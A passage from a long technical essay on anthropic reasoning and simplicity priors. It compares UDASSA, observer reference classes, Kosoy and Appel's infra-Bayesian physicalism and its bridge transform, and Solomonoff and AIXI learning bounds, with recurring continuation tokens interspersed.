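where simpler methods generally get more weight. If the two methods for the road have equal weights, you should be about 75 per cent confident that you live in the west.

This resembles UDASSA, which also adds up many ways of locating an observer and gives simpler ones more weight. But a program in UDASSA's sum can pick out a single person, such as the occupant of room 1, whereas the rules Dorr and Arntzenius give as examples spread probability over a whole population.

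The formula, however, allows a rule to give everything to one person. In the building with a million rooms, suppose that equal division gets a weight of 0.9 and the rule "everything to room 1" gets 0.1. You should then be about 10 per cent confident that you are in room 1. Under equal division alone, the probability would be one in a million, and under UDASSA, with the code used earlier, it would be 50 per cent.

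Dorr and Arntzenius accept that simplicity cannot be the only requirement, since some simple rules count rocks as observers. They say that the best way to exclude such absurd rules may also exclude every rule that gives unequal shares in finite worlds, but they leave this question for future work. If all those unequal rules are excluded, their proposal gives Anna and Ben equal shares, and simplicity affects the shares only in infinite worlds. Otherwise, the proposal retains some of UDASSA's favouritism.

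### Who counts as an observer

A wide reference class makes the definition of an observer important. If only five-toed bipeds count as observers, no evidence could reduce your confidence that you have five toes. If rocks count too, your being alive is strong evidence that the universe contains few rocks.

The physicist Sean Carroll objects to any rule that we should expect to be typical observers. He imagines two theories that differ only about whether 10 trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. If the only other observers are eight billion humans, such a rule gives you about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being human under the lizard theory. You could then almost rule out the lizards just from being human, without observing Tau Ceti.

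Dorr and Arntzenius accept this result for worlds with no other observers. They compare it to a theory on which nearly all human-like creatures have DNA with three or more base pairs. The discovery that ours has two would surely have counted against that theory. The same should hold for a theory about toes, even though people have always known how many they have, and Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that lizards are different in principle. The lizards might count only partly as observers, or not at all, if their minds are strange enough. Counting observers by degrees could also help when the number of observers is unclear, as with the computer that splits in two.

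They also show that the definition affects only your starting beliefs. Once you have reasonable beliefs, new evidence changes them according to how many of the people who shared your old evidence would also have the new evidence. People who never shared your evidence don't affect the calculation.

The two-step prior excludes the lizards from the start because they do not have your evidence. But it needs a standard for when two observers have the same evidence, and an example from Weatherson shows that feeling the same is not enough. A thousand copies of a student called Dakota sit in a circle of rooms whose colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring rooms apart. If people in neighbouring rooms must get equal probabilities, so must everyone in the circle, and a Dakota who sees green walls should think a red room as likely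 as a green one. Weatherson suggests that two people have the same evidence only if the situations one cannot distinguish from their own are exactly those the other cannot distinguish from theirs.

### Does privilege return with the observers?

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, asks why observers should get special treatment. In a well-known example, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know the date, SSA gives a probability of 5,000/5,003 that you live in the later century. But the calculation is the same if you have a green ball and want to know whether it came from a group of three or a group of five thousand. Burock also suggests "ant-thropics", in which we could use ants to test cosmological theories if those theories predicted different sizes for ant colonies, and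 ants are easier to define than observers.

Burock argues that defenders of observer-counting face a dilemma. If they say observers are special because they have a conscious point of view, then physical theories cannot give a probability for "I observe red", because those theories contain no terms for a conscious point of view. If they say observers are physical systems that process information, like a robot that reads "You are here" on a map and updates its record of its position, then he sees no reason to prefer one physical pattern to another.

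Dorr and Arntzenius had already argued that a reasonable prior does not need a sharp line between observers and everything else. Simplicity has no uniquely correct definition either, but people still use it to choose between theories. This answers the complaint that "observer" is vague, but it does not explain why observers matter.

The narrow class is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on a view about which creatures are special. Ants and lizards get no share because your evidence already shows that you are not one of them. Burock also argues that experiences nobody can tell apart should count as a single outcome, like indistinguishable marbles. That argument doesn't apply to Anna and Ben, because they have different doors and each of them can later go outside and look at the number.

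Whatever privilege remains is also weaker than the Cartesian kind. A general definition of observers does not shorten the description of a law of physics written around one person's camera. It affects who you might be, and everyone who meets the definition counts equally.

The narrow class still depends on the fixed rule for which physical systems have which experiences. UDASSA gives little weight to a crystal whose vibrations match your experiences only under a very long translation. But the two-step prior ignores the length of translations, so the crystal gets the same share as you unless the rule excludes it.

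## Fourth view: describe the world first and find the agent in it

The two-step prior describes worlds from no one's standpoint, but someone has to give it a rule for which physical systems have which experiences. Supporters of a fourth view instead treat the agent as one part of the world and have it look for itself in a description of a world. The most developed theory of this kind is Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism.

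### A simplicity prior over whole worlds

The simplest version of the view is called the embedded prior. It gives each whole world w a weight based on its description complexity, with no reference to anybody's data, and then drops every world without observers:

P(w) ∝ 2^(−K(w)) if w contains an observer, and 0 otherwise

The second step is known as "Descartes' update", since it uses the fact that the reasoner exists. Supporters call AIXI's prior solipsistic by comparison, because the agent's own data have a special role in all its hypotheses.

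The complexity of physics seems to favour the embedded prior. A prior over one's own observations gives most of its weight to very simple streams of data, such as a screen that stays black forever, so an agent with this prior should expect a nearly empty universe. Our physical laws take at least tens or hundreds of bits to state, which is a lot compared with an empty universe but may not be much more than a universe needs to contain an observer.

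A solipsist can reply by excluding every data stream too simple to be an observer's experiences. She then no longer expects an empty universe either. The complexity of physics therefore counts against ignoring that one is an observer, which is a separate mistake from measuring simplicity from one's own standpoint.

Supporters also point out that the laws of physics do not single out anyone's position. On the solipsistic view, the program behind our data happens to simulate a universe with no special position, then uses fairly complicated coordinates to pick out the one place it displays. Hutter could answer that this is the shortest kind of program anyone has found for data as rich as ours. But the solipsistic prior would have been just as compatible with a short law centered on the observer, and nobody has found one. This is some evidence for the embedded prior, which gives such laws little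 weight.

A further coincidence is that when I study the world outside my mind, I find a brain that seems to contain a copy of my mind. AIXI chooses its actions from outside the environment, so it has no reason to expect this, or to expect that dropping an anvil on its own computer would end its experiences. The coincidence is less surprising for someone who uses Solomonoff induction only to predict, because if the bridge rule reads her data off a brain, the world has to contain that brain.

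### Adding the agent's actions to the record

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made an early formal attempt in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where they build agents into the computation of the universe to various degrees. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence.

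Wyeth and Hutter examine a smaller change to AIXI. The original agent predicts only its percepts (its observations and rewards). Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole record of actions and percepts, as if a single source had produced both. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it.

The proof uses about the simplest environment possible, which repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. A person would soon notice the repetition, but Wyeth and Hutter show that for some uncomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept never settles at 1.

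The failure disappears for deterministic environments if the agent rescales its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1, as Müller does in his theory. The agent then learns any computable one, whatever actions it takes. The missing probability must therefore have gone to programs that print the record so far and then stop, rather than to the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. They also assume that an adversary picks the actions, whereas joint AIXI might never choose a sequence of actions that causes the failure.

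The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that covers the agent, how it learns and everything around it, including other agents. An ideal reasoner like AIXI is not computable, so no computable hypothesis can describe a universe that contains it. The paper solves this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. With such an oracle, an agent can consider universes that contain agents like itself, and its predictions converge on the truth.

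A simplicity prior makes these agents expect others to resemble them. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a second agent with an unrelated program of the same length adds another 1,000 bits, while one with the same program adds only a few. An agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

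Neither change to AIXI seems to help with the covered camera. Both kinds of agent stop treating their actions as coming from outside the world, but their hypotheses are still rules for their own stream of actions and percepts, and "all the pixels are black" is still a short description of those percepts.

### Sets of probability distributions

An agent cannot hold a complete description of a world larger than itself. Kosoy and Appel deal with this in another way, by letting hypotheses be incomplete. Their physicalism is based on infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent does not consider any distribution in the set more likely than another. Weatherson attributed the same kind of uncertainty to Al.

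Weatherson's ranges did not settle how to act, but infra-Bayesian agents have a rule, which is to choose the action whose expected loss is smallest in the worst case. Suppose the probability of rain lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Carrying an umbrella means 5 units of inconvenience in any weather, and getting wet means 10. Without the umbrella, the expected loss could be as high as 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent carries it. An agent that averaged the range to 0.4 would expect to lose only 4 without the umbrella, so it would leave the umbrella at home.

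In the interview with Filan, Kosoy uses an example to explain why she does not simply average. The even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a law, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent has considered. A Bayesian might assume that the odd bits are fair coin tosses when only a third of them are 1s. This mistake can prevent the Bayesian from finding the right law for the even bits, because every odd bit also affects the comparison between hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian can use a hypothesis that covers the even bits and leaves the odd ones completely open.

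### Beliefs about physics and about computation

A physicalist hypothesis is about both the history of the physical world and the outputs of programs. Each hypothesis can describe the physical world in its own vocabulary, such as particles, quantum fields or tennis balls. An agent with limited computing power doesn't know the output of every program, so it considers many possible lists of outputs. For example, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 may output 63 on one list and 42 on another. Kosoy and Appel call each complete list a computational universe.

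Some programs never stop and so have no output. The lists include an output for them anyway, which does no harm because no observation could contradict it.

A hypothesis Θ is a set of probability distributions over pairs (γ, φ), where γ is a list of outputs and φ is a physical history. Θ can connect the two by excluding some pairs. If a screen displays the result of a program, for example, Θ excludes every pair in which the screen shows something other than the output listed in γ. For technical reasons, whenever Θ contains a distribution, it also contains every version of it with some of the probability removed. The probabilities in these incomplete distributions add up to less than 1.

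### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis of this kind and determines which programs the world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if the physical history would have been different if the program's output had been different.

To express this, the transform adds a third item to each pair. This is a set α of lists, namely those that the physical history leaves open. If all the lists in α agree about a program's output, then the physical history fixes that output, and the program counts as running. The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), consists of every distribution over triples (γ, α, φ), complete or incomplete, that meets two conditions:

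- In every triple with a positive probability, γ is a member of α.
- Take any function s that turns lists into lists. Replace γ with s(γ) in every triple, discard the triples in which s(γ) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

The first condition ensures that the correct list is among those α leaves open. The second requires that swapping in any list α leaves open, without changing the physical history, produces a combination the hypothesis already allowed.

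A toy world has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp, which is on or off. The agent doesn't know what the program outputs. In the wired world, the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. Suppose the output is 0 and the lamp is off. Then α can't be {0, 1}, which would allow either output, because the hypothesis excludes an output of 1 with the lamp off. So α must be {0}, and the wired world runs the program.

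In the unwired world, the lamp is off whatever the program outputs. Changing the 0 to a 1 now gives a pair that the hypothesis allows, so α can be {0, 1} and the world need not run the program. But α = {0} also passes the test. An output of 1 is outside that α, so we discard the triple, which leaves an empty distribution, and an empty distribution always belongs to Θ. We therefore cannot use the transform to establish that the program is not running.

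In an intermediate case, the lamp is on with a probability of 90 per cent if the output is 1 and 30 per cent if it is 0. We can think of this lamp as following the program 60 per cent of the time and, regardless of the output, being on 30 per cent of the time and off 10 per cent. The world then runs the program with a probability of at least 60 per cent. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, this minimum equals the largest difference that the output makes to the probability of any physical event.

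It is only a minimum because a closer look at the lamp might reveal more. The lamp might contain a chip that runs the program every time and then sometimes scrambles the result.

### Why one distribution is not enough

With ordinary probabilities, the transform would count practically every program as running. Suppose that in the unwired world, the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2. The lamp leaves the output open, so α should always be {0, 1}. But the second condition lets us change every 0 to a 1, which makes the output 1 with a probability of 1. The hypothesis gives that output a probability of only 1/2, so this proposal fails the test. The only complete distribution that passes is the one in which α always contains just the correct output, and the program then counts as running even though nothing in the world depends on it.

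The agent must leave the probability of an output open before it can ask whether the world depends on that output. It must also leave the probabilities of its own actions open. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the part of the hypothesis in which its program follows that policy, then calculates the expected loss. If the hypothesis were a single distribution in which the agent was certain to raise its left hand, no part of it would remain when the agent considered raising its right. The expected loss would then be zero, so the agent would rate an impossible action as perfect.

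### How the agent finds itself

The agent is a program G, which takes a history of observations and actions as input and returns the next action. G has access to its own code, which is not difficult to arrange for a computer program. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, G checks whether the world described by the hypothesis runs G with a red room as input. This means checking whether that world would look different if G raised its right hand instead of its left on seeing red.

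Suppose that G can see only a red room or a green one, and then raises its left or right hand. The four possible lists of outputs are LL, LR, RL and RR, with the response to red first. For each of three worlds, the table shows the largest set of lists that can remain possible if every raised hand is a left hand.

| World | Lists left open | Inputs on which the world runs G |
|---|---|---|
| One robot in a red room | LL, LR | Red |
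| One robot in a green room | LL, RL | Green |
| One robot in each room | LL | Red and green |

The agent works out what it would observe in a world from the inputs on which that world runs G, so the hypothesis does not need a separate rule that turns physical states into the agent's observations.

Kosoy's agents choose a whole policy in advance instead of updating their beliefs as observations arrive. In the world with only a green room, G's response to red makes no difference, so the agent can ignore that world when choosing that response. This has much the same effect as learning that the room is red.

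The agent's existence can count as evidence in the same way. One of the two theories of biology compared earlier made the reasoner's existence 500,000 times as likely as the other did. A physicalist agent's policy is also 500,000 times as likely to matter under that theory, so the agent plans mainly for it.

The theory needs one more rule to let the agent trust its memory. Somebody might run G on a false history and give it memories of things that never happened. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the agent's policy only to histories that the world has run from the beginning, in which every remembered action is one that G would have taken. They also prove that in a world with a clean division between agent and environment, the theory gives the same expected losses as the ordinary framework. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't simulate the agent in situations that never arise.

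The original theory describes classical worlds, but the hardest part of an ordinary bridge rule may be deriving the pixels in a camera from a quantum wavefunction. Kosoy told Filan that she had a preliminary solution. Quantum theory gives probabilities for each measurable quantity, but some quantities cannot be measured together. Her hypothesis includes values for all of them, assigns each the usual probabilities and leaves the correlations between them open. She believed she could prove that the bridge transform then yields the normal predictions, but had worked out the details only for simple cases.

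### The covered camera again

In the earlier illustration, an exception that changes the fine-structure constant when one camera goes dark took 30 bits to specify in terms of observations and 1,030 bits in terms of physics. The higher figure applies to a physicalist hypothesis that locates the camera.

Physicalist hypotheses also cover computations, so the exception could instead be that the constant changes when the world runs G on an input in which every pixel is black. This avoids locating the camera, but the hypothesis then has to specify G, so Kosoy and Appel estimate the penalty as roughly the complexity of the agent's own source code.

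The penalty then depends on how complex the agent is. If G's code takes a million bits, locating the camera takes fewer bits, and the exception adds 1,030 bits as before. If G takes only 50 bits, the exception adds 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 bits, which is still much more than 30 but far less than 1,030. Kosoy and Appel argue that by their measure of intelligence, a highly intelligent agent must have a complex program. They add that this need not hold for agents with bounded priors, which limit the computing resources a hypothesis can use.

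They also consider measuring complexity relative to the agent's own code, which would make the Cartesian and physicalist frameworks roughly equivalent for selfish agents. Referring to the code would then add no complexity to a hypothesis, and the exception would again add little. So the theory avoids Cartesian privilege only if describing the agent adds complexity in the same way as describing any other object.

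The connection between physics and computation may also add hidden length to a hypothesis. Filan asked Kosoy whether a hypothesis has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. She answered that the prior includes all sorts of connections, and that the agent uses evidence to narrow them down. But if the correct hypothesis had to state separately that this particular robot's arm follows G, that statement would be much like a bridge rule and would make the hypothesis longer. To avoid the extra length, the connection would have to follow from general principles about how physical processes carry out computations.

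Nobody has yet proved how large these penalties are. Kosoy and Appel did not define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, although Kosoy thinks Solomonoff's would be easy to adapt.

### Why more computation can never be worse

A physicalist agent's goals also have to be stated in terms of computations. If it cared directly about paperclips, it would need a rule for translating quantum fields into paperclips. This would be another bridge rule, with the same problem as before. Once a hypothesis included it, it would take few extra bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

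The agent's loss therefore depends only on which programs run and what they output. An agent that wants paperclips can aim for the world to run simulations of some version of physics that contain many paperclips. For such an agent, a thing and a simulation of it are equivalent. It could not even prefer a quantum universe that simulates a classical one to a classical universe that simulates a quantum one.

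This causes trouble in the toy worlds. Suppose the program is a person suffering, and the agent's loss is 10 if the program runs and 0 if it does not. In the wired world the program certainly runs, so the loss is 10. In the unwired world it need not run, but the transform never rules out that it does. Because the agent judges each hypothesis by its worst case, it assigns the unwired world a loss of 10 too, and has no reason to prefer that world.

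Now suppose the program is a happy person, and the loss is 10 if it does not run. The wired world then has a loss of 0 and the unwired world a loss of 10, so the agent prefers the wired one. An agent of this kind can want programs to run but can never effectively want them not to, because running more programs never increases the loss if all else is equal. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

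The consequences are strange. For a selfish agent, no experience can be worse than death, and adding a copy of itself can never make things worse. An agent that cares about the whole world must regard the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. Yet people can easily imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it did not exist.

In the interview, Kosoy called the principle "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". She later described its apparent conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel had suggested several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. People who would rather die than suffer may be giving some probability to an afterlife. They also suggested that perhaps we should accept the consequences. None of these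 seems a convincing defence of the principle. Wanting a person's suffering to stop does not seem to depend on a mistake about physics or on a belief in an afterlife.

### Two copies in one world

Under the theory, a world either runs G on a given input or does not, so two computers running G on the same input count the same as one. Kosoy defends this with a series of cases like the flat computer that splits in two. Two servers running an AI in separate rooms seem to be two copies of it, and perhaps they still are if they stand side by side. But a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, and it is unclear whether that makes one copy or two. She concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies.

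Anna and Ben have had the same experiences so far. If we treat them as runs of one program, there is only one computation while their experiences are the same, and no further question about which of them you are. So the theory doesn't assign each of them a weight, and the lengths of their bridge rules, which could make such weights unequal, play no part in it.

The same question arises when Anna is about to see red and Ben is about to see blue. The world will run the program on both continuations, so a physicalist hypothesis predicts both but gives no probability of seeing red. Even if 999 people with the same past were about to see red and one was about to see blue, there would still be only two continuations, as long as the 999 remained identical. The two-step prior would give red a probability of 99.9 per cent in that case.

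How the agent should act then depends on its loss function. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel propose a loss function based on the best-off copy, which leads to odd bets. Suppose Anna and Ben can each accept a bet that pays $1 if they see red and costs $100 if they see blue. If they refuse, each gets nothing. If they accept, Anna gains $1 and Ben loses $100. The best-off copy is $1 better off, so the agent accepts. It would also accept a bet that pays $1 for blue and costs $100 for red.

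Infra-Bayesian physicalism thus avoids unequal observer weights by assigning no observer weights at all. This is a drawback for someone who wants to know what to expect. Kosoy and Appel suggest that, from a Cartesian perspective, a physicalist hypothesis may need an additional theory that predicts which of several copies "I" will experience. Such a theory would have to weight the copies somehow, so we would again have to choose between UDASSA's weights and equal shares.

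### A version without the monotonicity principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a later version of the theory, for which Kosoy devised the mathematics. It calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and replaces it with a "conservative" one. The new transform starts from the results of the old one and keeps only those in which α is as large as possible, so that the world runs no more computations than it has to. It then adds whatever else the theory requires.

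In the unwired world, the old transform allowed both α = {0, 1} and α = {0}. The new transform keeps only {0, 1}, so the agent can conclude that the program is not running. If the program is a person suffering, the unwired world now has a loss of 0 and the wired world a loss of 10, so the agent prefers the unwired world. The change also lets a selfish agent with several copies care about more than the best-off copy. For example, it could add up the losses of the different histories, and would then turn down both $1 bets.

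Making a hypothesis more specific never added possibilities to the result under the old transform, but it can under the new one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives an example, which we can restate with the lamp. While the agent has no idea of the output, the unwired world does not run the program. If the agent then adopts the more specific hypothesis that the output is 0, α can only be {0}, and the program counts as running. The lamp is off in both cases, and only the agent's belief about arithmetic has changed.

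This raises the question of whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world runs. Kosoy and Appel had already noticed that in the original theory, any mathematical fact that a hypothesis asserts counts as fixed by the physical world. They reply that an agent is part of the physical world, and that once it has learned that a program outputs 0, its memory depends on that output, so somebody who knows the agent is rational can agree that the world has computed it. The reply works if the agent calculated the fact or learned it from someone who had. It doesn't explain why a hypothesis that merely assumes the fact, about a world with no agent in it, should imply that the world runs the program.

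Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way to avoid monotonicity in 2021. They expected it to make it harder for the agent to learn, because an agent learns by making its hypotheses more specific. The 2025 version does not settle whether they were right. It names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest gap, and nobody has yet proved a bound on how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns which world it is in.

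## Whether evidence removes the privilege

Infra-Bayesian physicalism does without bridge rules, but it lacks a theory of learning and treats copies strangely. Someone who uses the ordinary universal prior may see no reason to switch. She can argue that a bridge rule adds only a fixed length to a hypothesis, and that an agent with a working camera soon collects enough data to outweigh the resulting penalty.

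### What a thousand bits cost

By Solomonoff's error bound, a bridge rule of 1,000 bits adds at most about 347 to the total expected squared error over an unlimited future, or about 0.347 per bit. Assigning probability 1/2 to something that is certain to happen gives a squared error of 1/4, so 347 equals the error from about 1,400 such guesses. It also equals the error from about 3.5 million predictions that each miss the right probability by one percentage point, which is fewer than the number of bits in a single colour photograph from a phone.

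This is a good defence of the ideal predictor, which doesn't even have to identify the bridge within the description. But the bound does not determine when the errors will occur or how much harm each will do, and it does not cover learners with limited computing power.

### Practical learners pay more

Kosoy and Appel consider this defence themselves. They first answer that practical learners need more resources than the bound suggests. Learners need more computing time because longer descriptions mean more hypotheses, and each has to be tested more often. Kosoy and Appel also argue that the amount of data a learner needs can grow faster than the length of the description.

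One of their examples concerns a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In a method called Thompson sampling, she plays each machine with the probability that it is the best one, given her results so far. Her regret is the amount by which her expected winnings fall short of what the best machine would have paid. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, found limits on regret that depend on the entropy H of the best choice, which measures how uncertain she is at the start about which machine is best. As *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) states the result, the expected regret over T plays is at most

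√(Γ × H × T)

Here Γ is the information ratio, the square of the expected regret on one play divided by the information the play yields about which machine is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as roughly the cost of each bit.

The average regret per play over T plays is at most √(ΓH/T), where H is the entropy, so ΓH/ε² plays are enough to bring it down to ε. If Γ stays fixed, this number of plays grows in proportion to the entropy, which fits Kosoy's later summary in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that regret grows as the square root of the entropy. Kosoy and Appel say that the number of plays needed for a given regret bound grows as the square of the entropy, but the formula gives a square only when Γ grows along with H, as it can when each option has many separate features to learn about.

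For an entropy of 1,000 bits and an average regret of 0.05, the formula gives 400,000 plays if Γ is 1 and 400 million if Γ is 1,000. A learner who makes ten choices a second would need at most about 11 hours in the first case and 15 months in the second. H measures only uncertainty about which choice is best, so details of a bridge rule that don't affect the choice don't increase H.

Kosoy and Appel's other example is a game in which the agent has to enter a password. In the version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the password has n binary digits. The agent receives a reward if it gets them all right. Otherwise it starts again, with no hint about which digit was wrong. There are 2^n possible passwords, so the agent needs about 2^(n−1) attempts on average. At a million attempts a second, a 20-bit password takes half a second, a 40-bit password six days and a 60-bit password 18,000 years.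 Each extra digit adds only about one bit to the description of the game but doubles the learning time.

The password game is consistent with Solomonoff's bound because the bound limits prediction errors. Someone watching the agent can predict "no reward" after every attempt and nearly always be right, even though the agent earns nothing.

A bridge rule is rarely like a password, though. If an agent has the wrong rule for its camera, it predicts the wrong pictures, and the pixels it gets wrong are clues to what is wrong with the rule. If it sends random commands to a robot's arm, it will see the arm move. A physicalist agent would also need as many attempts to guess a real password. The game rules out a general guarantee for agents that act, but it gives no reason to think bridge rules are especially hard to learn.

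### Bridge rules that predict different data

Evidence works quickly against a wrong bridge rule that predicts the wrong data. Suppose the wrong rule is 50 bits shorter than the right one, so the starting odds favour it by about 10^15 to 1. If the right rule predicts every pixel with certainty and the wrong one does no better than a coin toss, each pixel halves those odds. The odds are even after 50 pixels, and after 70 they favour the right rule by about a million to one.

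Smaller differences take longer to detect. If the right rule correctly gives an event a probability of 60 per cent each time and the wrong rule gives it 50 per cent, each observation provides about 0.03 bits of evidence on average. It then takes about 1,700 observations for the right rule to become as probable as the wrong one, which is still very few for a camera. An agent can therefore quickly eliminate most of the rules under which it is a clump of dust.

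### Events that have not happened yet

Kosoy and Appel also point out that once an agent has eliminated the bad hypotheses, the remaining ones predict fairly well, and data that would separate them may arrive slowly. Some hypotheses make the same predictions until a particular event occurs, like the theory that physics changes when a towel first covers the camera. If the odds between two such theories are a billion to one on the first day and the event never occurs, the odds are still a billion to one a century later.

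Solomonoff's bound still applies to such events. All the predictor's errors about them count towards the same finite total, so the expected number of large errors is limited. But the bound doesn't take into account how much an error matters. A forecast that is ten percentage points too low adds 0.01 to the total, whether it concerns the colour of a pixel or the explosion of a reactor.

An agent that chooses its own actions can also prevent the decisive event from ever happening. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with the dogmatic prior, a universal prior that gives most of its weight to a hypothesis under which the agent gets zero reward forever if it departs from a certain policy. This can be any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. While the agent follows the policy, the hypothesis behaves exactly like the ordinary universal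 mixture. The prior weights the hypothesis and the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

As long as the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99 per cent confident that any departure from the policy would lead to zero reward forever. With reward measured on a scale from 0 to 1, it expects less than 0.01 from departing, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, although it would get half of them right by tossing a coin.

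A small difference between machines is enough for this. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only a seven-bit interpreter to run the ordinary machine's programs. On a more ordinary machine, the threatening hypothesis may have so little weight that the agent can ignore it, but following the policy will never reduce that weight further.

The agent could get the missing evidence by exploring. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent that explores more than AIXI and whose average performance approaches the best possible, whichever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

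### Copies that data cannot separate

Data cannot correct the odds between Anna and Ben while their experiences are identical. Suppose Anna then sees red and Ben sees blue. Ben's bridge rule is three bits longer than Anna's, so both expected red with a probability of 8/9, and Ben's squared error is (8/9)², or about 0.79. This is consistent with Solomonoff's bound, because Ben's three extra bits raise the limit on his total error by 3 × 0.347, or about 1.04, which is larger than his error here.

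Once Ben has seen blue, he knows that he is not Anna. But he has learned nothing about whether 8/9 was the right probability, because one of them was going to see blue in any case.

The choice of universal machine therefore matters more here than it does for ordinary prediction. Suppose that 100-bit interpreters translate between two machines in both directions. Changing machines can then make Anna's and Ben's programs each up to 100 bits longer or shorter. If Anna has a three-bit advantage on the first machine, the theorem allows anything from a 203-bit advantage for her to a 197-bit advantage for Ben on the second. When two machines differ this much in the weights they give to hypotheses about the weather, a few hundred bits of relevant data can outweigh the difference. But evidence that Anna and Ben both see changes both of their weights by the same factor, so no amount of it reduces the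 difference between the machines.

Machine dependence causes similar trouble for agents that act. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. A standard measure of an agent's intelligence averages its rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. They also show that any computable policy, even doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some universal prior.

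### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were the natural one, the odds between Anna and Ben would have a definite value. Müller tried to find such a machine in 2010, before he developed his theory of observer states, and Leike and Hutter discuss his attempt. He considered how easily universal machines simulate one another, giving more probability to simulations with shorter interpreters, and looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but none exists. Leike and Hutter say that the earlier proposal to require a short interpreter on a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of that machine.

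Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes to use the universe itself. He defines the complexity of a message x as the volume V of the smallest physical machine M that can emit it:

C(x) = min { V(M) : M emits x }

The prior probability of a machine then falls exponentially as its volume increases. Rigging a machine in favour of a particular string therefore lowers its prior probability, because the extra information takes up space. Özkural uses this point to answer Raatikainen, who objected to algorithmic information theory by numbering programs in bizarre ways. Although a mathematician can number programs in any order, a physical machine needs space to store a shuffled order.

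Özkural acknowledges that science does not yet have a complete description of computation at the lowest level of the universe. He also says many everyday problems would be infeasible unless the machine had prior knowledge about them. According to Özkural, Solomonoff had found an objective machine of his own but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

The proposal also leaves choices open. Özkural suggests energy and several other quantities as alternatives to volume, and the proposal also needs a rate at which probability falls with size. He says the unbiased rate would be 1, and he favours measuring volume in Planck units, which come from the fundamental constants of physics. A cubic micrometre, roughly the size of a bacterium, contains more than 10^86 of these units. At a rate of 1, the odds against a machine that much larger than another would be more than e^(10^86) to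 1. Özkural allows that a smaller rate may be preferable, but does not say which. His measure also relies on knowledge of physics, whereas the universal prior was supposed to assign probabilities before we had any such knowledge.

### Which bridge rule is shortest?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, they would still need to know which bridge rule is shortest. The thought experiment "God's weird coin toss" shows how hard that is to work out. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten identical people in a row of ten rooms. The rooms are numbered with the first ten primes from left to right, and the hats in them get larger from right to left. A pigeon sits on every second hat and sings a pop song, and one of the pigeons will later make a great invention. If the coin lands tails, God creates ninety rooms of the same kind.

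SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10, and SSA gives it 1/2 if these people make up the reference class. The probability under the universal prior depends on whether the shortest bridge rule uses the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of. The table compares four candidates, using the same code for numbers as the earlier million-room example and assuming that both worlds take the same number of bits to describe.

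| How the bridge rule finds a person | Odds of the leftmost room against the rightmost, after heads | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| By the prime number of the room | 64 to 1 | 49% |
| By the rank of the hat, starting with the smallest | 1 to 64 | 48% |
| By an address of the same length for everyone in both worlds | 1 to 1 | 10% |
| By a random choice among the people in the world | 1 to 1 | 50% |

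If you don't know which rule is shortest, you might reasonably treat all ten people alike. But the equal shares would then come from your ignorance of the shares the universal prior assigns, not from the prior itself. You also still wouldn't know how likely heads is, since the four rules give probabilities between 10 and 50 per cent.

### A million coin flips

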